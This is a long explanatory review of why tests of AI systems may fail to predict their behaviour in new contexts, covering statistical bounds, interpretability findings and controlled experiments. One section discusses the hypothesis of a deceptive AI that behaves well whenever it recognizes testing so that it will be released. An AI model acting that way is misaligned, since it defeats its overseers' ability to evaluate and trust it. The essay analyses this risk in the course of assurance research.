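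For language models, it is hard to make tests independent and to sample them at random from actual use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 outputs per model, generated from only 90 prompts. If failure depends mainly on the prompt, 9,000 outputs without a failure would count as only about 90 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be 3.3% rather than 0.03%, and even that would require the 90 prompts to be a random sample of what users type. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that testers don't have to assume independence if they include their doubts about it in the calculation and accept a more cautious bound.

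Failures are also harder to detect because people may disagree about what counts as one. The stress-testing researchers forecast failures in use by multiplying each model's failure rate by the expected number of queries. Gibberish made up 6.1% of the outputs of one model, GPT-OSS, so the forecast for a million queries can change by up to 61,000 failures depending on whether gibberish counts. A judge that overlooks failures also weakens the bound. The bound doubles if the judge misses half of the failures at random, and no number of tests will reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses.

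### A correct bound for the wrong mix

Context causes the most problems for the remaining condition, that tests and use have the same mix of inputs. Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines and gets half of the questions asked on behalf of a relative wrong. These make up 0.1% of the questions in the laboratory and 10% in use.

Each laboratory test has a 0.1% chance of being such a question and, if it is, a 50% chance of failing, so it fails with a probability of 0.05%. The chance that 3,000 tests show no failure is 0.9995³⁰⁰⁰, or about 22%. The tester would then report, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 0.1%. In use, the relatives' questions alone produce a failure rate of 5%, so the true rate is at least 50 times the reported bound.

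The tester's arithmetic is right, and the failure rate on the laboratory's mix is below 0.1%. The mistake is to apply that bound to a different mix. A much smaller test on the right mix would have been more informative. With a failure rate of 5% in actual use, 59 questions drawn at random from that use have a 95% chance of including a failure, while the 3,000 laboratory questions had a 78% chance.

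The tester can repair the bound by capping how much more common any situation is in use than in the laboratory. Suppose situation *i* makes up a share *tᵢ* of the tests and *uᵢ* of use, and the system fails in it with probability *fᵢ*. The failure rate is then the sum of the *tᵢfᵢ* in the laboratory and the sum of the *uᵢfᵢ* in use. If no *uᵢ* is more than *R* times the matching *tᵢ*, the failure rate in use is at most *R* times the laboratory rate. After *n* tests without a failure, the rate in use is therefore below 3*R*/*n* with 95% confidence.

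In the example, the relatives' questions are 100 times as common in use as in the laboratory, so *R* must be at least 100. If *R* is exactly 100, the bound rises from 0.1% to 10%, which is consistent with the true rate of 5%. To lower the bound to 0.1% again without changing the mix of tests, the tester would need 300,000 tests without a failure.

Bishop and Povyakalo work through a similar case. They divide 3,000 tests among five kinds of demand, one of which gets only six tests. If that kind makes up 10.2% of demands in operation instead of 0.2%, the frequency ratio is 51, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 5.1%. Six passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% on that kind of demand, so an exact calculation gives a bound of 39% of 10.2%, or 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind lowers the bound to about 0.2%, so a tester who suspects which situations are too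 rare in the laboratory can fix the problem with relatively few extra tests.

The cap has to come from knowledge of how people will use the system, because the test results contain no information about that use. It also has to hold for every distinction that affects the system's behaviour. A tester might know that relatives ask at most 10% of the questions but not how many of those relatives write in a hurry, in Portuguese or about a child. If a situation arises in use but never in the laboratory, no finite cap exists, and the 3,000 tests put no limit on how often the system fails in it. The number of such failures is then limited only by how often the situation arises.

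This problem is older than modern AI. Littlewood and Strigini call it a truism that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another. They add that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, or even knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment places on software. Bishop (2002) made some progress in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* by adjusting a reliability bound according to how often each segment of the program's code runs in the new environment. This helps little with a neural network, which runs much the same code in every environment.

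### When failures must be extremely rare

Where a failure could kill people, even tests that perfectly match use may not be enough, because too many would be needed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

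Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a popular shortcut in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But if two of them actually fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century, probably never see it happen, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

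Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a different calculation. An observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure should put the chance of another *t* hours without one at *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 999,000 is one in 1,000. Anyone who is confident of a million hours after a test of 1,000 must have been nearly as confident before the test. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running time. Tests would almost never catch one of these faults, but many of them together could make a system unreliable.

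The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on driverless cars. It starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, and about 96 people would die over that distance if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers.

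A fleet of 3,000 cars at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in five months. But a fleet that large is usually already in service, so the public bears the risk before the cars are shown to be safe. The miles are also evidence only about the roads and weather in which the cars drove them, and a major change to the network puts their relevance in doubt. More frequent harms take far fewer miles to test. Americans report 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' rate is no higher.

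Airliners do meet targets near one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but not through testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that engineers first examine the design until they have good reason to believe it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of this, *n* hours of testing without a failure support a prediction of about 10*n* more failure-free hours, whereas Littlewood and Strigini's observer would have only an even chance of *n* more. The engineers don't need to cover the whole life of the fleet at once. If the first year involves 100,000 hours of flight, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough, and that year's experience then supports the prediction for the next.

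Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach can't yet be used for neural networks, because nobody understands the networks' internal workings well enough to be 95% confident that they contain no faults. They recommend trusting the network as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check its outputs and can override it. A conventional program might, for example, reject any steering command that would take a vehicle beyond safe limits. They concede that such guards often need AI, since a guard can't stop a car from hitting a cyclist unless it recognizes the cyclist. They therefore recommend several different layers of protection, so that the whole system doesn't depend on any one network.

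The traditional route also has weaknesses. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that expensive analyses showing that accidents are improbable enough for a regulator to approve a system are "so often wrong". The tenfold gain from testing depends on confidence in the design, which can be misplaced.

Most uses of chatbots don't require aviation standards of reliability. If one failure in 1,000 is tolerable, 3,000 tests may take a language model only a few hours. For such systems, running enough tests is easier than getting a representative mix of them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testing at this level is still very demanding, because the tester has to reproduce the real environment and sample from it accurately.

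### The safety test objection

Danaher's "safety test objection" is that rigorous tests in a confined setting should ensure that an AI is friendly, which is much more than these engineers expect of testing. Danaher formulated it in a discussion of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as something that critics of AI doomsayers might say. It follows the example of driverless car makers, who first test their cars in limited, safe environments.

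Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, replies that this plan can end in a "context disaster" and uses two barrels to explain the statistics. Random draws from barrel A support guarantees about further draws from barrel A, but not about barrel B. In his analogy, barrel A is a weak AI under its developers' control, and barrel B is a much more capable AI acting in the world.

This part of the reply is sound and requires no special assumptions about advanced AI. It is the same proviso that applies to the rule of three, and the assistant that fails on relatives' questions illustrates it. It shows that the objection is wrong to say "ensure", but not that disaster is likely, or even that the tests are uninformative, because two barrels can have similar contents. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that simple mathematics doesn't settle the question. Yet he says that people who expect alignment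 to be difficult would rate their surprise at such a disaster at only about 1 on a scale of 1 to 10. They need further assumptions to justify so low a rating.

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is to produce smiles. While it is weak, the best way to do so is to make people happy, and it passes every test. Later it learns to build molecular machines and fills the world with microscopic smiling faces. This story assumes that the AI consistently pursues a single goal, that the goal differs from what its makers wanted, and that it gains powers its makers could not safely test beforehand. An ordinary change of context does not imply any of these. DeepSeek-R1 wrote worse code when the prompt changed, but as far as one can tell from the figures, its errors did not serve any goal.

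Testing also relies on the important assumption that the system isn't deceiving its testers. Bostrom argued that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would behave well during testing so that its makers would release it. Yudkowsky compares it to a con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday doesn't show whether he is honest, because an honest person and a con man would both hand them over.

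Passing many tests can make an ordinary fault very unlikely without making deception any less likely. Suppose that before testing, a developer gives a 90% chance that an AI is safe, a 9% chance that it has a fault that causes failure in 1% of laboratory tests, and a 1% chance that it is deceptive, meaning unsafe but well behaved whenever someone tests it. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of the fault has fallen to less than one in 100,000. The chance of deception has risen slightly, to 1.1%, because the tests have nearly ruled out the fault but can't distinguish a deceptive AI from a safe one. More tests of the same kind won't lower it.

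A fault that appears only in a context missing from the laboratory would also go undetected in these tests. Adding that context to the tests will reveal an ordinary fault, but a deceptive AI will still pass as long as it can tell that it is being tested. The deception argument therefore depends on the AI having a hidden aim, wanting to conceal it and recognizing tests, and only recognizing tests has much to do with context.

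Danaher objected that Bostrom's view has "profound epistemic costs", since it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares people who hold this view with sceptical theists, who say that apparently pointless suffering may serve a divine purpose beyond human understanding. In a summary for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, Danaher explains that sceptical theists use the gap between God's knowledge and ours to block the inference from "this evil seems pointless" to "this evil is pointless". The possibility that an AI is treacherous similarly blocks the inference from "it seems safe" to "it is safe".

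Yudkowsky replies that the two cases aren't equally plausible, because everyone understands why a con man would cultivate a warm handshake, but it's hard to see how malaria could fit into a benevolent plan. That seems right about con men, but the dispute is over whether an AI would have a con man's motives. The calculation also partly supports Danaher. Passed tests can't dispel a suspicion of deception, but they don't give any reason to adopt one either. Someone who started out thinking the probability of deception was one in a million would still think it was close to that afterwards.

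Yudkowsky limits the argument to the short-term consequences of outward behaviour and says that evidence to test the suspicion has to come from somewhere else. He suggests monitoring the AI's thought processes and keeping records that it can't erase, so that its makers can catch the first intention to hide something before the AI is able to hide it.

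## Evidence from inside trained networks

Researchers can test whether a real network adds up many weak cues by changing its training data and seeing what it still learns, or by tracing its internal computation and altering parts of it. The first method has produced strong evidence that image classifiers rely on cues too faint for people to see. The second suggests that language models often reach an answer through several pathways at once, some of which researchers can identify.

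### Cues that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) divides the useful features of photographs into robust and non-robust ones. After an adversary slightly alters an image, a robust feature still indicates the right class, but a non-robust feature can indicate a wrong one. Both kinds help a network classify unaltered photos, so ordinary training does not favor one kind over the other.

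The team first built a training set in which only robust features were useful. They started with a network made robust by training on adversarial images. For each photo in the original set, say of a dog, they took an unrelated photo, adjusted its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded to it almost as it did to the dog photo, and labelled the result "dog". Any features the robust network ignores come from the unrelated photo, so they can't help predict the label.

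A new network trained in the ordinary way on this set was right on 85.4% of normal test photos and 48.2% of adversarially altered ones. A network trained on the original photos scored 95.3% and 4.5%. When the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one, the scores were 87.7% and 0.8%. Ordinary training can therefore produce a much more robust network if the fragile cues are missing from the data.

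For the second training set, the team altered each photo so slightly that people could hardly tell, but enough for an ordinary network to classify it as a randomly chosen class. They then labelled the photo with that class. A photo of a dog, for example, might be altered so that the network classified it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". To a person, almost all the labels would look wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of normal test photos, where guessing would give 10%. On a second collection, with nine groups of animals, the figure was 87.9%.

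To test whether the alterations had added a faint but robust trace of a cat, the team made another version in which each class always got the same wrong label, so that all dogs became, for example, horses. A network that relied on visible shapes would learn to call dogs horses and get normal dogs wrong. Accuracy was still 43.7% on the first collection and 64.4% on the animals.

These results show that cues invisible to people can be enough to classify photographs, and that networks learn them even when more obvious cues are available. They don't show how many such cues there are or how weak each one is. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, so a weighted sum of ten thousand faint pixel patterns counts as a single feature. The results are consistent with many weak features adding up, but also with a few strong cues that are easy to reverse.

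Such cues don't explain every adversarial example either. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes some as "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one set of weights and don't use features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that Ilyas's team tested usefulness only for networks that learn from labelled images, and argues that a truly useful feature should also help networks trained in other ways.

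The experiment also supports the idea that separately trained networks rely on the same fragile cues and so are fooled by the same images. The team trained five network designs on the set whose wrong labels were assigned by a fixed rule. The better a design learned from this set, the more often adversarial images made for the original network also fooled a normally trained network of that design.

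The same cues can also fail without an adversary. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the mislabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. A network that could learn only from non-robust features classified 59% of tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The team then compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which discourages the use of such features, on clean images and on images with defects such as blur, noise and changed contrast.

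| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue, with defects | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retina, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retina, with defects | 27.7% | 60.9% |

A hospital that tested both networks on clean images would choose the one that does far worse on poor images. The pattern held for four of the five collections, but not for the chest X-rays for pneumonia. The defects were artificial and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so Mouton and colleagues call for tests on data from independent sources.

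Networks also use cues that people can see but wouldn't rely on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) mentions image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it, a cue that is missing when the fish is in a river.

### Recalling a fact

Language models allow a more direct check, because researchers can measure how much each part of the model contributes to its prediction of the next word. The model gives every possible next word a score, which is approximately the sum of contributions from the model's parts. These parts include attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position.

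Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model, completes sentences such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They found four kinds of contribution:

- Subject heads respond to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of things connected with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- Relation heads respond to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject.
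- Mixed heads do both.
- MLP layers also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one.

Suppose the subject adds two points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds two points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then wins with four points, although neither contribution alone could have picked it out. The paper gives a similar example, a test of whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds a point if the number is even, another adds a point if it is divisible by 3, and the model subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only if both conditions hold.

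Subject heads respond even when the information they supply is irrelevant to the question. If the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, a subject head still raises the score of "basketball". The model normally answers correctly because other contributions outweigh this one, so a test of its answers can miss the head's effect. In a context that weakened the other contributions, the model could answer "basketball".

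Here the model adds up partial evidence, but from a few kinds of fairly strong contribution instead of thousands of faint ones. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten. They suspect that models generally add up simple circuits rather than use a single complicated one because adding takes fewer steps, but they haven't shown this.

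These pathways also run in one direction, from the subject to the fact. This may partly explain why models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. A model's ability to name the Colosseum's country therefore doesn't establish that it can name the building from a description.

### Superposition and the tools for separating features

Sharkey and colleagues report that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so tracing a computation through single neurons rarely works. The usual explanation is superposition, the overlap of features that Gorton and Lewis also identify as a cause of adversarial examples. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the layer's activity points in that feature's direction.

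If one feature is active with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and the other two read −0.5, which a threshold can turn into 0. If two features are active, each reads only 0.5. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is 0. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. An unusual context that combines them would cause errors even if the network handled each feature perfectly by itself.

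*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they packed in more features per dimension, but it drew no firm conclusion about real networks. Gorton and Lewis later found that making ResNet18, a full-sized image network, more robust also changed its superposition.

To separate the overlapping features, researchers train a second network to reproduce the activity of the first, or the output of its layers, with a much larger set of artificial units. Training penalizes both reconstruction errors and having many units active at once, so each unit tends to respond to one recognizable thing. Researchers label each unit by reading the texts that activate it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used 30 million such features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic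 released in October 2024.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to connect these features in an attribution graph, which maps the computation behind one output on one prompt. The influence of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times the strength of the connection. A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so a program removes the less important ones. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

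In these graphs, the total input to each feature is exactly the sum of the incoming influences. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the researchers freeze the nonlinear parts of the model at their values for the given prompt, which makes the computation linear around that prompt. The exact sum is therefore not evidence that the model itself reaches its output by simple addition. The evidence comes from how many pathways carry the total and from what happens when researchers suppress or replace features in the original model.

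### Parallel pathways and changing roles

Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways active on almost every prompt they examined. When the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", one pathway goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, while another goes straight from Dallas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the indirect pathway affected the answer even though the model also had a direct one.

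When a model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the sum is near 92 and another computes that its last digit is 5, which together give 95. Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes a similar process in a model's addition module, which computes remainders separately and then combines them. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 when the sum is divided by 2, and 4 when it is divided by 5 or 10.

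The feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Here a test of plain addition does provide some evidence about citations, because both depend on the same feature. But the test doesn't check whether the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition, which it must also do to predict the year.

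The same feature can have opposite effects in different contexts. The features for 4 + 5 normally push the model to answer "9". In "(4 + 5) * 3", other features detect that another step follows, and the 9 becomes an intermediate result on the way to 27. A tester who saw only problems like 4 + 5 might conclude that these features simply produce the answer "9".

Changing the language of a prompt has a smaller effect. When Lindsey's team asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual were active in all three languages. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified graph for all three. So a correct answer in English is reasonable evidence that the model will also be correct in French, but the two answers don't depend on exactly the same features.

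### Countless weak connections or a few features

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks it is misleading to see these examples as parts of a machine that people could learn to read. His textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) classes AI among complex systems, for which methods that examine components in isolation fail. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article he co-wrote in AI Frontiers, describes such systems as having "countless weak nonlinear connections" and compares neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule.

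They argue mainly that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might fill a paragraph. Such an explanation has to leave out the many unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and the risks often lie in those cases. As evidence of a poor record, they also cite Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading tool for extracting features. The decision followed disappointing results, which included doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

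Interpretability researchers can point to cases in which a few groups of features clearly affect a model's output. In one, Lindsey's team described to a model a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Its features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of the other diagnosis it had represented.

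The compression argument is convincing for whole models but is weak evidence about single answers. A complete account of a model may need terabytes even if one sentence can explain why it said "Austin". Conversely, showing that a few features can change an answer doesn't prove that they normally decide it. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an opposite, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength, which could overwhelm many weaker cues that would ordinarily decide the answer.

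The favourable cases are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple responses. In a less clear-cut medical case, the model suggested asking a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles about chest pain. The features for acute coronary syndrome contributed to this answer but got only weak input from any listed symptom, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two likely diagnoses.

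Image classification best fits the picture of a network relying on many weak cues, at least when tiny changes spread across an image can reverse the answer. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) reports that ordinary training on three common image datasets produced mostly non-robust features. Recalling familiar facts, doing short sums and making textbook diagnoses fit the picture of a few pathways, each made up of many features. Messier judgements probably fall in between, but this is partly a guess because the available tools work least well on them.

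### Explanations that hold only for some inputs

Even a correct explanation may not carry over to another context. An attribution graph describes one prompt, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) concludes that the preeclampsia graph can justify only "local" trust, for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. AI Frontiers gives two examples of explanations that failed to carry over. Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared in a different collection of text. In DeepMind's Chinchilla, a group of neurons that seemed responsible for a task did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

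Hendrycks and a co-author prefer to find and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to broad properties such as honesty. This avoids tracing every connection, but researchers still need a set of examples to find the patterns. Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes, a related method for finding known concepts in a network's activity, detect correlations and need carefully chosen data. A pattern found in one context could therefore fail to hold in another, just as a test result can.

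The tools also miss part of the computation. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, extracted features replace part of the original model. For a small 18-layer model, this substitute chose the same next word as the original in only half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret these corrections. When someone asked Claude for malware in scrambled spelling, the graph for the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the method failed on the kind of unusual input that a tester would most want explained.

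The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to one earlier word rather than another. When Claude was asked to choose the year World War II ended, it correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph showed information flowing from that option to the answer, but not how the model had recognized 1945 as correct.

A missing feature is also hard to interpret. Lindsey's team found that Claude sometimes represents a rhyming word before starting the line that will end with that word, but found such features in only about half of the poems. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which re-examines the result on openly available models, repeats the team's caution that the tool may have missed some features or the model may not always plan. A tester looking for a feature that signals danger would face the same ambiguity. Lindsey's team therefore say that failing to find a problem using their present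 methods should reassure people only slightly.

An explanation of a network's mechanism can still suggest which contexts to test. In Claude, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model therefore correctly answers a question about Michael Jordan and declines one about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. But when asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the familiar-name features were active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A tester who knew about this mechanism would try obscure questions about famous people, which separate tests of famous names and obscure facts could miss.

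## Controlled experiments that keep the task and change the context

The most direct way to measure context sensitivity is to give a system the same task in two contexts and compare what it does. This requires no access to the network's internals. CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, but added an industry and a place in the same prompt, so the effect of each remained unclear. A well-controlled experiment changes one part of the context, keeps everything else the same, and checks that the difference in behaviour is larger than random variation.

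Noise matters because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even an identical prompt can produce different answers. In tests for *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, researchers extracted lists of flaws from reviews, once with the original prompt and once with a paraphrase. The lists from the two prompts had an overlap score of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Two runs of the original prompt scored only 0.68, so the 0.75 is not evidence that the change in wording had an effect.

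Average scores can also hide the effect of a context. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) added distractors to reasoning problems and tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Its answers changed from right to wrong on 14.8% of the problems and from wrong to right on 14.6%, so its accuracy barely moved even though almost three in ten answers had changed. These changes are visible only because the study compared the results for each problem with and without the distractors. Some of them may be noise, which a second run of the original problems would measure.

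D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call such a comparison of matched versions a contrastive evaluation. A shifted evaluation instead compares average scores on two different collections of inputs. It is often easier but gives less information about what caused a difference.

### The background of a picture

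Some of the clearest early experiments used photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a network to identify animals in pictures from camera traps, the automatic cameras that biologists leave outdoors. The training pictures came from ten places in the American Southwest. The network misidentified 19% of the animals in pictures taken on other days in the same places, and 41% in pictures of the same species from nine new places in the region.

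Cropping the pictures closely around the animals reduced the error rates to 8% in familiar places and 20% in new ones, which is still more than twice as high. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups of places, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. But the lighting, the camera and the animals' distance from it could all have contributed, because a shifted evaluation doesn't control for them.

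In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. One network was right on 96.2% of the original pictures and on 76.3% of those with a random background. Pasting also leaves visible traces, so the drop of 20 points can't all be attributed to misleading backgrounds. The researchers therefore made another set in which a dog, for example, was pasted onto the background of a different dog picture. Accuracy on that set was 82.3%, so only 6 of the 20 points came from giving the object the wrong kind of background.

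This corrected gap was between 6 and 14 points for the pretrained networks that Xiao's team tested, and between 13 and 22 points for networks that the team trained on a smaller set of pictures. The worst case was much worse than the average. For 87.5% of the objects, the team could find a background that made a standard network name the background's class instead of the object's.

Training on images with randomly mixed backgrounds made a network 17.3 points more accurate on such images but less accurate on ordinary ones. Backgrounds help identify objects in ordinary photographs, so a network that ignores them loses useful evidence. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system will be used on objects in unusual settings, such as a cow on a beach.

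Current image models are still sensitive to context. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, placed objects in 1,137 scenes and ranked the pairings from closely related to unrelated. In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the pairings became less related, by a total of 9 to 19 percentage points. The models included CLIP, so learning from text as well as pictures did not remove the effect.

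The steady decline appeared when the researchers measured a scene's strangeness by how image classifiers themselves arrange their classes. The curves looked quite different when they used the meanings of the class names or a dictionary's hierarchy of concepts. Some scenes, often ones with buildings or other signs of people, even made objects easier to recognize as the mismatch grew. Testers therefore can't reliably predict where a model will fail from common sense about how far a context is from normal.

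In one model, Bersch and his co-workers also looked at the evidence from separate patches of each picture. In some of the failures, many patches still supported the right object, but the final answer didn't reflect them. The new background had changed how the network combined its evidence, without hiding the object from it. A simple correction that used these patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points on the pictures tested.

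### One test score, many possible networks

D'Amour's team asked whether networks with the same test score also behave alike in a new context. They started with a simple epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, the number of cases grows at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the average number of days a person stays infectious. An observed rate of 0.2 per day fits *β* = 0.3 and *D* = 10 as well as it fits *β* = 1.2 and *D* = 1. With the first pair, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and with the second about 1.5%. Early case counts can't distinguish between the two, so the forecast depends on which pair the fitting program happens to return.

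Training a network raises the same difficulty. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning examples set aside for testing from the same source as the training data. The procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

Researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and the same data, changing only the seed for the random numbers used in training. On the ordinary test, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on the pixelated pictures, and their ordinary scores gave little indication of which would do better.

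All 50 networks did far worse on pixelated pictures, so underspecification explains the differences between them but not the drop from 76% to 20%. The drop fits the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, in which fragile cues improve accuracy on the data, so every accurate network learns them. The networks differ because the data leave some choices open, and D'Amour's team see some hope in this because a developer may be able to choose a network that does better in new contexts without losing accuracy in the old one.

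The researchers found similar differences in systems closer to practical use. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their final training. Their accuracy varied more from network to network on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were nearly identical in how well their confidence matched their actual results on all four familiar camera types, but they clearly differed on the new one. Only 287 pictures came from the new camera type, though a statistical test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra variation.

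Another experiment used 100 versions of the language model BERT, trained to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Each was right 96.0% to 96.5% of the time. The researchers then checked how closely each version's treatment of "he" and "she" followed the actual share of women in various occupations. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some versions relied on occupational stereotypes much more than others, even though their accuracy was nearly the same.

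Networks that get the same score on a test can therefore behave differently in conditions the test didn't cover. Anyone who wants to know how a network behaves with a new camera has to test that particular network with that camera, and repeat the test after retraining, even if the training data and the score stay the same.

### Wording, layout and rigid scoring

Experimenters can vary many more kinds of context with language models, including the wording and layout of the question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which such changes had large effects. Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat, released in 2023, scored 45 percentage points lower with the worst wording of a prompt than with the best.

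*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to say which of four animals does not lay eggs. When the researchers changed the heading "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the model switched its answer from dogs to chickens. They hid words and reran the model to calculate how much each combination of words contributed to the correct answer. The combination of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" contributed 0.52 with the original heading and −0.06 with the new one. Most of the important combinations changed considerably even when the answer stayed the same.

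But some of the reported sensitivity comes from how the tests are scored. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flaw or Artifact?* that many benchmarks use rigid rules, such as looking for an exact phrase or comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed options. Such scoring can mark a right answer wrong because of its form. The team tested seven models with 12 versions of each prompt and compared the usual scoring with that of another language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

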